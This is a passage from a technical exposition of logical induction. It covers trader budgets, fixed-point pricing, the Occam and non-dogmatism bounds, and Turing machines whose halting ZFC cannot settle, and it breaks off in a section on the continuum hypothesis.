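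A budgeting step then limits each trader's losses to b dollars. Suppose a trader with a budget of $2 is down $1.50 in some plausible world and orders a trade that could lose another dollar there. Only 50 cents remain, so the step halves the trade. In general, the step finds the ratio of the possible loss to the money left in each plausible world and divides the trade by the largest ratio, or leaves the trade unchanged if no ratio is above 1. If the original trader's net worth falls to −b or lower in some plausible world, the step cancels all its later trades. A trader whose net worth never falls that low trades as it would without a budget.

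Nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader may lose before it starts to win, so the algorithm tries every whole-number budget. The trading firm multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by the weight 2^(−k−b), then adds them up over all k and b. On day n, only the first n traders take part. Budgets larger than the most a trader could have lost by then don't change its orders, so their terms combine and the infinite sum becomes a finite order.

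In the last step, the market maker has to set prices even though the firm's orders depend on those prices. For example, let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy χ whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would balance its orders. But if its orders change continuously with the price, then between a price at which it buys and a price at which it sells, there is one at which it does neither.

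To price many sentences at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The map takes a list of prices, adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy, subtracts the number it would sell, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit in any world. If the firm's only order is for 0.6 − p shares at price p, the fixed point is 60 cents. If the order is for 2 − p shares, the firm buys at every price, and the fixed point is $1.

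A fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the market maker searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Sentences that the firm doesn't trade have a price of zero. Over all days, the firm gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which is one dollar.

Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer had used the same idea in 2005, under the name "defensive forecasting", to forecast a series of events. Forecasting one yes-or-no event at a time doesn't require Brouwer's theorem. If a gambler's order is a continuous function of the price, the forecaster picks a price at which the order is zero. If there is no such price, the forecaster picks 1 when the gambler buys at every price and 0 when the gambler sells at every price. The gambler's capital then never grows, whatever happens. In that setting, each event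 is settled before the next forecast, whereas a mathematical sentence may stay open for any length of time, which is why logical induction needs plausible worlds and a separate budgeting step.

### How a weight limits a trader's gains

Let G be the gain of trader k with budget b in some plausible world. In the same world, the firm gains 2^(−k−b) · G plus the weighted gains and losses of everyone else. No one loses more than their budget, so the others together lose at most the sum of 2^(−k') · 2^(−b') · b' over all traders k' and budgets b'. The factors 2^(−k') add up to 1 and the factors b' · 2^(−b') add up to 2, so this loss is at most $2. The firm's total gain is less than $1, and therefore

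2^(−k−b) · G − 2 < 1, or G < 3 · 2^(k+b).

Garrabrant and colleagues use only the fact that G has an upper limit, and they do not write out the number. The logical induction criterion follows from this limit by contradiction. If a trader exploited the market, its losses would be bounded, so a large enough budget would leave its trades unchanged. Its gain would then eventually exceed the limit, which is impossible. The trader misses the first k − 1 days, but this changes its gain only by a fixed amount.

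The table applies the limit to traders that never risk as much as a dollar, so b = 1. Each trader pays 50 cents a share, bets only on sentences that the deductive process later proves, and waits for each proof before betting again. One version always buys a single share. The other starts with 50 cents and always stakes everything it has, so its capital doubles with each bet.

| Place in the list | Weight | Limit on gains | Winning bets, one share each | Winning bets, everything reinvested |
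|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/64 | $192 | fewer than 384 | at most 8 |
| 20 | 2^(−21) | about $6.3 million | fewer than 12.6 million | at most 23 |
| 1,000 | 2^(−1001) | about $6 × 10^301 | about 10^302 | at most 1,003 |

For the single-share trader in place 1,000, the limit places no constraint on any period that anyone could observe. The trader that reinvests makes at most k + 3 bets at half price. This bound depends on the logarithm of the trader's weight, as the loss bound for the universal mixture does.

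The table counts only sentences on which the trader bets. While its money is tied up in one unproved theorem, the market can misprice others without penalty from this trader. If the proofs take longer and longer, the bets become rare and the 1,003 errors may be spread over an enormous number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for an inductor over a theory that can describe computations, no computable function gives a day after which the price of a provable sentence stays within a given distance of 1. Such a function would let us decide whether any given sentence is provable. We would search for a proof while checking the price after the day given for each distance, and if the sentence had no proof, its price would eventually be further below 1 than the function allows for a provable sentence.

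Traders' starting weights matter much less once a proof has appeared. A trader can then buy 2^n shares of the theorem on day n without risk. If this trader is 20th in the list of traders, the limit on its gains keeps the theorem's price on day 60 within 10^(−11) of $1.

### Why a trader is not a hypothesis

In a comment on Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham calls the traders "bookies" and describes the firm as a super-bookie formed from a weighted combination of them all. These weights resemble a prior over traders, but they are not probabilities, whereas the prior weight of a hypothesis is usually the probability that it is correct. The probabilities of rival hypotheses sum to 1 because at most one of the hypotheses is true. Any number of traders can be right at the same time, and their weights have a finite total only so that the firm's losses stay finite.

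A hypothesis in the universal mixture assigns a probability to every finite string, but a trader can bet on a few sentences and ignore the rest. If φ costs 30 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of receiving a dollar, without knowing what φ means. A trader that has noticed that some slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2 can buy shares in the sentence that the program's next output is one of these numbers, without betting on which. In cousin_it's example of even- and odd-numbered bits, a trader that bet only on the even-numbered bits would have profited from each of them.

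A market behaves like a Bayesian mixture if each trader assigns a probability to every event and divides all its money between "yes" and "no" shares of the next event in proportion to its probabilities. The price that balances the market is then the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. If the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability it gave the event, divided by the market price, so wealth updates by Bayes' rule. Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock analysed markets of such bettors in 2012, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge the strong resemblance to their own method.

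In the logical induction algorithm, by contrast, the weights 2^(−k−b) never change. A trader's past gains only increase how much its budget allows it to risk. The 2017 paper says that how the algorithm updates its probabilities "is not very transparent" and leaves open whether a more principled description exists.

In the same comment thread, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a coauthor of the paper, explained that if an efficient program can write down two sequences of sentences whose truth values usually agree, their prices become close, except where the market can predict the differences. He added that if a polynomial-time program can imitate how mathematicians make good guesses, a trader can use it to make the prices at least as accurate as those guesses. Mike Shulman doubted that many real mathematical analogies can be written as two lists of statements that correspond one to one. His objection limits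 what the theorem covers in practice, since a trader has to turn any insight into orders for particular sentences.

Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) keeps hypotheses but allows them to be partial. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions, such as all those under which every even-numbered bit is 0. For any countable list of such sets, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge to every set on the list that contains the true distribution. The forecaster learns the even-numbered bits without needing a hypothesis that describes the odd-numbered ones.

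*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices. An agent faces a sequence of decisions, and each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the rewards they promise. Like the logical induction criterion, this requirement applies equally to long and short programs.

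### Weights from program length

The criterion contains no weights. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it meets the criterion, so a logical inductor could price every sentence at zero for the first million days. Description length can therefore constrain the traders only through the algorithm that sets the prices, and the paper's algorithm weights each trader by its place in the list.

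The paper doesn't specify the order of that list. Suppose the list contains prefix-free codes for the pairs of machine and clock, in order of length. A trader with a 100-bit code may then be as late as place 2^100, or about 10^30. At that place, if the trader never risks as much as a dollar, the limit on its gains is a dollar amount with about 4 × 10^29 digits. If its weight were based on its 100 bits instead of its place, the limit would be 3 · 2^101, or about $8 × 10^30. For a trader that reinvests everything, the same change would reduce the maximum number of winning bets at half price from about 10^30 to 103.

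The paper does not discuss such weights, but its proof works for them with almost no change. Let ℓ be the length of a trader's code, and give the trader with budget b the weight 2^(−ℓ−b). These weights are computable. By Kraft's inequality, the factors 2^(−ℓ) add up to at most 1, so the other traders still lose at most $2 in total. Only finitely many of them trade on any day, and neither the budgeting step nor the market maker's search depends on how the weights were chosen. The limit on gains becomes 3 · 2^(ℓ+b).

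All traders with codes of at most n bits can join on day n. If the trader in place 2^100 still had to wait until day 2^100, its larger weight would be of little use. Admitting up to 2^n traders by day n makes the algorithm much slower, but the criterion doesn't limit the forecaster's own running time.

Ordering traders by program length also makes a large budget less of a problem. Each additional dollar of budget doubles the limit on gains, so the guarantee is very weak for a trader that may lose $50. A copy that makes the same trades at a hundredth of the size needs a budget of only $1, and its code is only a few bits longer, to specify the scale. In an arbitrary list, the copy might come much later.

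Unlike the speed prior, these weights do not depend on running time. A clock that allows n^100 steps takes only a few more bits to write than one that allows n², so traders with these two clocks have almost the same weight. The clock excludes only programs that do not run in polynomial time.

The choice of programming language matters in the same way as it does for the universal mixture. For traders that reinvest, switching to a language whose interpreter takes 300 bits can add about 300 winning bets to the limit.

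### Weights from true description complexity

A trader's code may be much longer than the shortest program that prints it. Let K be the length of that shortest program. By the coding theorem, computable weights can exceed 2^(−K) by at most a constant factor, so description complexity limits the weights of traders as it does the weights of hypotheses. The largest weights this bound allows, up to a constant factor, are 2^(−K), but K is not computable. With those weights, no program could compute the firm's order, and the definition of a market requires computable prices.

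The firm could instead use estimates of 2^(−K) that rise over time, but the proof fails if it simply multiplies each day's trade by the latest estimate. Suppose the estimate is 1/1024 while a trader gains $99, then rises to 1/4 just before the trader loses $100. The trader is down only $1 overall, but the firm, ignoring the budget factor, has gained about 10 cents and lost $25. A trader's budget therefore no longer limits how much the firm can lose on that trader, and the $2 bound on total losses no longer holds.

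Separate accounts solve this problem. This construction is not in the paper, but it needs only the paper's inequalities. On day n, the firm runs every program of at most n bits for n steps on a prefix-free universal machine. When a program p of length |p| prints a trader's code, the firm opens a new set of accounts for that trader, one for each budget b, with fixed weights 2^(−|p|−b). Each account starts empty and copies the trader's orders from that day on. By Kraft's inequality, the factors 2^(−|p|) again sum to at most 1, so all accounts together can lose at most $2.

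Eventually the shortest program for the trader's code halts, and the firm opens accounts with weights 2^(−K−b). From then on, the trader can gain at most 3 · 2^(K+b). The budget b must cover losses from the day the account opens, because the new account does not inherit earlier profits. A trader that exploits the market also exploits it from any later starting day, so the criterion still holds.

So rising approximations work, but with a delay that nobody can compute in general. A 100-bit program may run for 2^1000 steps before it prints a trader's code, and its accounts open only after that many days. Until then, the trader depends on accounts from longer programs that halted sooner. In the long run, the weights 2^(−K) give traders with highly compressible codes a better guarantee than weights based on ordinary code lengths.

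Garrabrant and colleagues use rising estimates in a different place, inside a single trader that buys underpriced sentences. They use this trader to prove the lower bound on the prices of sentences that the axioms do not refute.

### A cap on program length

A stricter proposal would exclude every trader whose code is longer than L bits, leaving at most 2^L traders. The paper proves no theorem about such a cap, but it notes that the method works with other sets of traders, such as those that run in linear time, though the resulting market has fewer of the desirable properties.

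Some properties would survive because one short program can combine the trades of infinitely many long ones. The paper's proof that prices converge uses a different trader for each sentence φ and each pair of prices p and q, with p below q. The trader buys φ below p, sells it above q, and always holds between zero and one share, so it can never lose more than a dollar. A single program can list all combinations of φ, p and q, and start running the trader for the ith combination on day i at a scale of 2^(−i). Together these traders can lose at most a dollar, and they gain without limit if any price keeps crossing from below some p to above some q. If L is large enough to admit this program, every price converges, even for sentences much longer than L bits. The paper's lemma on "parametric traders" combines families of traders in the same way.

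A short program can also learn a long pattern from the published theorems. If the truth values in some sequence repeat every million places, a trader can wait for the first million to appear and then bet on the repetition, so its code doesn't need to contain those values.

Provability induction, however, fails under any fixed cap. Each trader's clock is part of its code, so the cap leaves only finitely many clocks. For some exponent c, all of them allow fewer than n^c steps on day n, once n is large enough. Let φn be the sentence that joins n^c copies of "0 = 0" with "and". Every φn is a theorem, and a polynomial-time program can write down the sequence. But for large n, no remaining trader has time to write φn on day n, so the firm does not trade it and the market maker gives it a price of zero. Another fixed price for untraded sentences would not help, because the negations are also too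 long for these traders to write, and their prices should approach 0 while the theorems' prices approach 1.

Arbitrarily long programs are therefore needed only for the guarantees that cover every sequence a polynomial-time program can write, including provability induction and the learning of frequencies, such as how often 7 appears in the digits of π. For any one sequence, some cap L is large enough to admit a suitable trader, but no fixed L is large enough for all sequences. A cap that rises each day eventually admits every trader. The original algorithm already has a limit of this kind, because it admits only the first n traders on day n.

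## The price of a sentence that no proof settles

A share in an independent sentence φ, one that the axioms neither prove nor refute, never pays out. The logical induction criterion still constrains its price, because the criterion depends on what a trader's holdings are worth in each plausible world. On every day of the market, φ is true in some plausible worlds and false in others.

### One share at each halving

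Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that starts with one dollar and watches a single sentence φ. The trader buys one share of φ when its price falls below 1/2, a second when it falls below 1/4, a third below 1/8, and so on. The shares cost less than 50, 25 and 12.5 cents, and so on, so the total stays below a dollar.

Suppose the axioms don't refute φ but its price tends to 0. The trader keeps buying forever. On every day there is a plausible world in which φ is true, and after m purchases the trader's net worth in that world is more than m − 1 dollars. In worlds where φ is false, it has lost less than a dollar. Because its possible gains are unbounded while its losses are bounded, the trader exploits the market, which no polynomial-time trader can do to a logical inductor. The limiting price P∞(φ) must therefore be greater than 0.

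If the axioms don't prove φ, the same argument shows that the limiting price of ¬φ is greater than 0. The limiting prices of φ and ¬φ add up to 1, so P∞(φ) is less than 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this pair of results non-dogmatism. They compare it with Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's name for the advice to assign probabilities of 0 and 1 only to statements that are logically false or true. A Bayesian needs this rule because conditioning never moves a probability away from 0 or 1.

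This trader buys only one share for each halving of the price, so the guarantee is very weak. Suppose it were at position 20 in the market algorithm's list of traders, where the limit on gains is about $6.3 million. It could buy about 6.3 million shares before reaching the limit, and by then the price of φ could have fallen to about 2^(−6,300,000). A trader at the same position could instead wait for a price of 2^(−23) and spend its dollar on 2^23 shares, or about 8.4 million. That purchase would exceed the limit on gains, so the price could not stay much below 2^(−23).

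### The Occam bound

Buying in bulk also gives a bound that covers all sentences at once. It uses the prefix complexity κ(φ), the length of the shortest input prefix that causes a fixed universal machine to output φ. For every logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every sentence φ,

P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)) if Γ does not refute φ, and

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)) if Γ does not prove φ.

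Garrabrant and colleagues call these the Occam bounds. Proving them takes a single trader that covers every sentence, because separate traders would give each sentence its own constant. That trader cannot determine in advance which low-priced sentences the axioms will later refute, so the proof gives each sentence φ its own allowance of 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars. By Kraft's inequality, the allowances add up to at most one dollar.

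There is one such trader, T_k, for each whole number k. On day n, T_k goes through the first n sentences in a list of all sentences. For each sentence φ, it has an estimate that rises toward 2^(−κ(φ)) as more programs produce their output. If φ costs less than this estimate divided by k + 1, T_k buys shares of φ, up to a total of k + 1 over all days. Orders must change continuously with the price, so the order grows from nothing at this threshold to all the remaining shares at half the threshold.

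Each share costs less than 2^(−κ(φ))/(k + 1), so k + 1 shares cost less than the allowance. An estimate that is still too low delays purchases but never causes overspending. For example, if κ(φ) = 20 and k = 7, the allowance is 2^(−20) dollars, or about a ten-thousandth of a cent. T_7 buys at prices below 2^(−23), and once the estimate is accurate, it finishes buying its eight shares at any price of 2^(−24) or less. In a world where φ is true, the eight shares are worth $8.

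Suppose that Γ does not refute φ, but P∞(φ) is below 2^(−κ(φ))/(2k + 2). The estimate eventually comes close enough to its limit for T_k to buy all k + 1 shares. φ is true in some plausible world, where these shares are worth k + 1 dollars. T_k has spent at most one dollar across all sentences, and its other shares can't have negative value, so its net worth in that world is at least k dollars.

If no constant C worked, there would be such a sentence for every k. A single T_k might not exploit the market, since a gain of k dollars is finite, but a combination of them would. One such combination runs T_4, T_16, T_64 and so on at scales of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and can lose at most a dollar in total. At full scale, the jth trader gains at least 4^j dollars in some plausible world. At its reduced scale that is 2^j dollars, so the combination's gains have no upper limit. The combination runs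 in polynomial time because T_k makes no trades before day k, and the paper's lemma on parametric traders covers such families in general. Exploiting the market this way would contradict the logical induction criterion, so some C must work.

The upper bound follows from the lower one. If Γ does not prove φ, it does not refute ¬φ, so the lower bound applies to ¬φ. Adding a fixed piece of code to any program for φ gives a program for ¬φ, so the complexity of ¬φ is at most a constant larger than that of φ. A smaller C makes up for the difference.

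### Other ways to set the allowances

The proof uses only that the allowances have a finite total and that a program can approximate them from below. The same argument gives a bound P∞(φ) ≥ C_w · w(φ) for any weights w(φ) with these two properties. For example, w(φ) could be the probability that Demski's random grammar produces φ, or 2^(−Kt(φ)), which also penalizes running time. By the coding theorem, any such weights satisfy w(φ) ≤ c · 2^(−κ(φ)) for some constant c. The weights 2^(−κ(φ)) are therefore the largest possible up to a constant factor, so the Occam bound implies all the other bounds of this form.

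The bound could be false if the total were not finite. Let a be a name that the axioms don't mention, and consider the sentences "a = 0", "a = 1", "a = 2" and so on. Γ refutes none of them, but at most one is true in any world that satisfies Γ, so their limiting prices add up to at most 1. At most ten of them can have a limiting price of 0.1 or more, and the same reasoning rules out any fixed positive minimum price for all unrefuted sentences.

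### The constant, the day and the long sentence

The proof works by contradiction and gives no value for C, but the limit on gains does give one in the version of the market algorithm that weights traders by code length. Suppose T_k has a 10,000-bit code when k = 2^10,003. It always risks less than a dollar, so its gains stay below 3 · 2^10,001 dollars, which is less than k. It can therefore never buy all k + 1 shares of an unrefuted sentence, and every unrefuted φ has a limiting price of at least 2^(−κ(φ))/(2k + 2). So C is at least about 2^(−10,004), or roughly 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the trader's code in bits. A different universal machine would change κ and therefore C.

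For a single sentence, such a constant can affect the bound more than κ(φ) does, so the bound is more useful for comparing sentences within a family. A typical number N with a million digits has a complexity of about 3.3 million bits, so the bound allows the price of "a = N" to be as low as about C · 2^(−3,300,000). The number 10^999,999 also has a million digits, but a short program can print it. If a 300-bit program writes out the sentence "a = 10^999,999", the sentence's limiting price is at least C · 2^(−300).

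The bound applies only to limiting prices. On any given day, the market algorithm gives nonzero prices to only finitely many sentences, so it prices all but finitely many unrefuted sentences below the bound. Other inductors can misprice every sentence on some days, because an inductor still satisfies the logical induction criterion after any change to its prices on finitely many days, a property called closure under finite perturbations.

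To prove this, suppose a trader exploits one of two markets that differ on only finitely many days. The trader might react to the altered prices in the other market, but it can be modified to make the same trades as before. These trades cost a different amount on only finitely many days, so the trader's net worth changes by a bounded amount, and the modified trader exploits the second market too. A logical inductor can therefore assign probability 1 for a day to the claim that Euclid's parallel postulate follows from his other axioms, without changing its limiting prices.

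The bound also allows long sentences to have high prices. Theorems of any length have a limiting price of 1, and long independent sentences can have high limiting prices too. For example, the limiting price of "a = n" tends to 0 as n grows, so the limiting price of "a ≠ n" tends to 1 even though the numerals get longer. A long sentence's limiting price is also at least the minimum guaranteed for any shorter sentence that implies it. If ψ is a sentence of a million symbols, the limiting price of "the twin prime conjecture is true or ψ is true" is at least that of the twin prime conjecture.

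### Theories with infinitely many axioms

Suppose an inductor starts from pure logic, in a language with a membership symbol ∈ that Γ has no axioms about. If ZFC is consistent, each of its axioms has a positive limiting price. But ZFC has infinitely many axioms, and a positive probability for each one doesn't guarantee a positive probability that they are all true together. If each had probability 1/2 independently of the others, the whole theory would have probability zero.

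The Occam bound does not rule this out. Let φn be the conjunction of the first n axioms. A fixed program can write out φn given n, so κ(φn) is at most a constant plus K(n). But K(n) has no upper limit, so the bound for φn comes arbitrarily close to zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem, uniform non-dogmatism. If a program can list the sentences φ1, φ2, … and they are together consistent with Γ, then there is an ε > 0 such that P∞(φn) ≥ ε for every n. The proof again uses one trader for each k. The trader buys shares of listed sentences priced below 1/(k + 1) and stops when it holds k + 1 shares, so it spends less than a dollar. If the limiting prices came arbitrarily close to zero, it would get all its shares. All the sentences it bought would be true in some plausible world, where its net worth would be at least k dollars. Combining the traders for different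 k would give unlimited gains.

The Occam trader needs a separate allowance for each sentence because its sentences may contradict one another, leaving perhaps only one of its purchases worth anything. The sentences on a consistent list are all true in the same world, so a single allowance of one dollar covers the whole list. ε still depends on description length, in this case the length of the program that lists the axioms. When the market algorithm weights traders by code length, each extra bit in that program adds about a bit to the trader's code and so roughly halves the guaranteed ε.

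The theorem, applied to the conjunctions φn, implies that the set of all completions of ZFC has positive probability. So does the set of all completions of PA, which has probability zero under M. The theorem also makes it possible to condition on a growing list of axioms. To condition a market on a sentence, we divide the price of "φ and the sentence" by the price of the sentence and cap the result at 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor over Γ on a growing list of axioms gives a logical inductor over the larger theory, provided that a polynomial-time program writes the list. We can therefore get an inductor for PA by starting with one for pure logic and conditioning on one more axiom each day. There is no such guarantee for M, because the probability it gives to the axioms added so far tends to zero.

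### Bits that the axioms leave free

Logical inductors can also forecast ordinary data if the language includes basic sentences b1, b2, b3 and so on, which Γ doesn't mention, with bn meaning "the nth bit is 1". For a string σ, P∞(σ) is the limiting price of the sentence that the bits begin with σ. For 01101, this sentence is "not b1, and b2, and b3, and not b4, and b5". Unlike M, P∞ loses no probability from one bit to the next, because the prices for σ0 and σ1 add up exactly to the price for σ.

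Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P∞ dominates M, so P∞(σ) ≥ C · M(σ) for some constant C > 0 and every string σ. This is stronger than the Occam bound. For a string of n zeros, 2^(−κ) approaches zero as n grows, because the program has to specify where the string ends. M stays above a fixed positive number, because one program prints zeros forever. But the values M(σ) can't serve as allowances, because the strings of each length have a combined weight above some fixed positive number, which makes the total over all lengths infinite.

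The trader has one dollar to spend across all strings. It buys the sentence for a string σ only if the price is less than 1/(2k + 2) of the current estimate of M(σ). Averaged over sequences with the weights that M gives them, every cent spent buys shares worth at least 2k + 2 cents. If P∞ did not dominate M, some string would stay cheap enough for the trader to keep buying until the average payout reached k + 1 dollars. The total weight under M is at most 1, so at least one sequence would then pay at least k + 1 dollars. The axioms do not constrain the bits, so this sequence occurs in a plausible world, where the trader's net worth is at least k dollars. Combining the traders for different k again gives a contradiction.

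On any sequence, a forecaster who could condition P∞ on the bits seen so far would have a total log loss at most −log C bits greater than M's. No program computes P∞, but the market's daily prices converge to it.

The domination is strict, because M does not dominate P∞. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with a procedure that runs all programs in parallel, listing the sentence b_e whenever program e prints 1 and "not b_e" whenever it prints 0. The list is consistent, so by uniform non-dogmatism P∞ gives positive probability to the set of sequences that agree with it. Every such sequence separates the programs that print 1 from those that print 0. M gives this set probability zero, by the same kind of argument as for completions of PA, so no constant multiple of M is as large as P∞ everywhere.

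Since M dominates everything that a program can approximate from below, no program can approximate P∞ in that way. The coding theorem's upper bound on priors therefore does not apply to P∞, even for sentences such as "a = 0" and "a = 1", which share a total probability of at most 1. A weaker upper bound does apply to them, although the paper does not state it. Suppose a program could consult an oracle that reveals whether any given program halts. It could then compute P∞(φ) to any accuracy, by asking day after day whether the price of φ will ever again move by more than a given amount. The coding theorem also holds for programs with an oracle, so

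P∞("a = n") ≤ c · 2^(−K′(n)),

where K′(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n with the help of the oracle. This upper bound can be far above the Occam bound. For example, let n be the number whose binary digits are the first million bits of the probability that a universal machine halts on random input. Without the oracle, n has a complexity of about a million bits, but with it a short program can print n. The two bounds therefore leave room for a limiting price anywhere from about 2^(−1,000,000) to some moderately small number.

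### A machine that ZFC cannot settle

The sentences "a = n" and bn are independent because the axioms don't mention their symbols. Sentences about ordinary computations can be independent too. For example, a Turing machine can go through all proofs from the axioms of ZFC and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC can't prove that it does. Such a proof would amount to a proof in ZFC that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

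*The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) describes another such machine, R, which allows a more direct argument. R lists the theorems of ZFC and halts if it finds "R never halts". If ZFC proved that theorem, R would halt. ZFC can verify any finished calculation, so it would also prove that R halts and would be inconsistent. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, R never halts and ZFC cannot prove that it never halts.

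Consistency alone does not make these sentences independent, because a consistent theory might still prove the false statement that the machine halts, as *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018) explains in an appendix. To rule this out, we need a stronger assumption, for example that every machine ZFC proves to halt does halt. The two halves of the Occam bound therefore rest on different assumptions. For an inductor over ZFC, the limiting price of "it never halts" is below 1 if ZFC is consistent, but we need the stronger assumption to show that it is above 0.

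A machine with n states and two symbols is a table with 2n entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. An entry either makes the machine halt or specifies a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state. It therefore has 4n + 1 possible values, and the whole table takes about 2n · log(4n + 1) bits. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) gave the first small example in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known example as of late October 2026 has 215 states. The accompanying table lists some of the machines in between.

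| Date | Found by | States | Bits in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson | 7,910 | about 236,500 |
| May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | 748 | about 17,300 |
| August 2025 | Andrew Wade | 432 | about 9,300 |
| 13 October 2026 | Mira | 254 | about 5,100 |
| 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer | 230 | about 4,500 |
| 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | 215 | about 4,200 |

The 7,910-state machine tests a combinatorial statement by Harvey Friedman, who has not published a proof that the statement is independent. O'Rear's and Wade's machines search directly for a contradiction in a theory that is weaker than ZFC and takes fewer states to encode. This theory omits the axiom of choice and the axiom of regularity, which rules out infinite sequences of sets in which each set is a member of the one before.

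In a pair of notes by Ligocki and House, House explains why the weaker theory is consistent exactly when ZFC is. Within the weaker theory, we can restrict every statement about sets to the well-founded ones, which contain no such chains. The theory proves that all the axioms of ZF, including regularity, hold for these sets. We could therefore translate any proof of a contradiction in ZF, line by line, into a proof of a contradiction in the weaker theory. A second translation, which uses a class of sets that Gödel defined, deals with the axiom of choice in the same way. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), the theory that the 230-state machine uses appears to need only one axiom schema, a pattern that generates infinitely many axioms.

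Such machines are hard to check by hand. Ligocki warned that the results down to 432 states might contain minor bugs, because he knew of no one who had formally verified them. The three smallest machines in the table have proofs in the proof checker Rocq, which their authors wrote with the help of the language models Claude and, for the 230-state machine, GPT.

No machine with five or fewer states can have this property. Researchers have proved whether each of them halts on a blank tape, and according to BusyBeaverWiki, the proof uses no techniques beyond those of ZF. Scott Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states or fewer are enough for independence from ZF.

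Let H be the sentence "the 215-state machine never halts". A fixed program can turn a machine's table into such a sentence, so κ(H) is at most about 4,200 bits plus a constant. If ZFC proves no false statements about halting, then P∞(H) is between C · 2^(−4,200) and 1 − C · 2^(−4,200), with the constant absorbed into C. Prices of 1 cent and 99 cents both satisfy these bounds easily. The 215-state machine tightens the bounds for larger machines that test ZFC's consistency, because two such sentences have the same limiting price if ZFC can prove that their machines halt under the same condition.

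The number of states alone doesn't determine the price. Another post by theHigherGeometer (November 2026) reported an even smaller machine, with 192 states, that halts if and only if New Foundations, a different set theory, is inconsistent. ZFC can prove that New Foundations is consistent, so it can also prove that this machine never halts, and the limiting price of that sentence is 1.

### Every finite step and the whole run

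If ZFC is consistent, then for each number n it proves that the 215-state machine has not halted by step n, because a proof can go through the first n steps one at a time. Each of these sentences therefore has a limiting price of 1. By provability induction, for any computable function f, the price on day n of "the machine has not halted by step f(n)" also tends to 1, even if f grows so fast that nobody could run the machine for f(n) steps.

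Garrabrant and colleagues state the corresponding result for proofs. If a theory is consistent, an inductor's price on day n for "this theory has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) symbols or fewer" tends to 1. They point out that a naive forecaster could match this by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. Inductors also learn to recognize inconsistent theories. If a polynomial-time program lists only inconsistent theories, the price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to 1, even if the contradictions take much longer to find.

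The limiting price of H is still below 1. No matter how many of the machine's steps the deductive process has checked, the machine halts at a later step in some plausible world. A trader that sells "it halts" at a low price therefore always faces a possible loss. The Occam trader buys "it halts" if its price falls too low.

In the limit, "it halts by step n" has price 0 for every n, but "it halts" has a positive price. This price comes from models of ZFC in which the machine halts at a step that comes after every ordinary natural number. Logical inductors therefore violate Gaifman's condition, which requires the price of H to equal the limit of the prices of "it has not halted by step n". Because a program can approximate their limiting prices, Sawin and Demski's theorem implies that they could satisfy the condition for all such universal claims only by giving probability zero to some true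 sentences of the next more complex form.

Someone who believes that ZFC is consistent can condition the market on H, which produces a logical inductor over ZFC + H in which H has a limiting price of 1. But another machine can search for contradictions in ZFC + H, and if this theory is consistent, the limiting price of the sentence that this machine never halts is again below 1.

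## The continuum hypothesis

A sentence about whether a machine halts is true or false of the ordinary whole numbers, even if ZFC cannot settle it. The continuum hypothesis (CH), which concerns the number of points on a line, is also independent of ZFC, but mathematicians and philosophers disagree about whether it has a truth value.

Two sets have the same size if their members pair off with none left over. The set of whole numbers has size ℵ0 ("aleph-null"), the next larger infinite size is ℵ1, then comes ℵ2, and so on. In 1874 Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers, which correspond to the points on a line, do not pair off with the whole numbers, so there are more than ℵ0 of them. He later conjectured that there are exactly ℵ1. If he was right, every infinite set of reals has the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all reals. David Hilbert put the question first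 on his list of open problems in 1900.

### How Gödel and Cohen proved independence

In 1938 Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute CH unless ZFC is inconsistent, and he published the full proof in 1940. The proof uses a restricted universe of sets, L, which he built in stages. Each stage adds only the sets that a formula can define from those already present. Stage ω follows stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, and collects everything in them. The construction then continues with stage ω + 1 and on through all the ordinals, the numbers that extend counting beyond the finite. All the axioms of ZFC hold in L.

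Gödel treated each real as a set of whole numbers and showed that every such set in L appears at a countable stage, meaning one preceded by no more stages than there are whole numbers. Any set x of whole numbers in L belongs to a countable sample of L that obeys the same laws. Relabelling the sample's members to close the gaps turns it into a countable stage of L, which still contains x because the relabelling leaves whole numbers alone. There are ℵ1 countable stages, and each contains only countably many sets, because there are only countably many formulas. So L has ℵ1 reals, and CH is true in L. If ZFC refuted CH, CH would be false in L, so ZFC does not refute CH, assuming ZFC is consistent.

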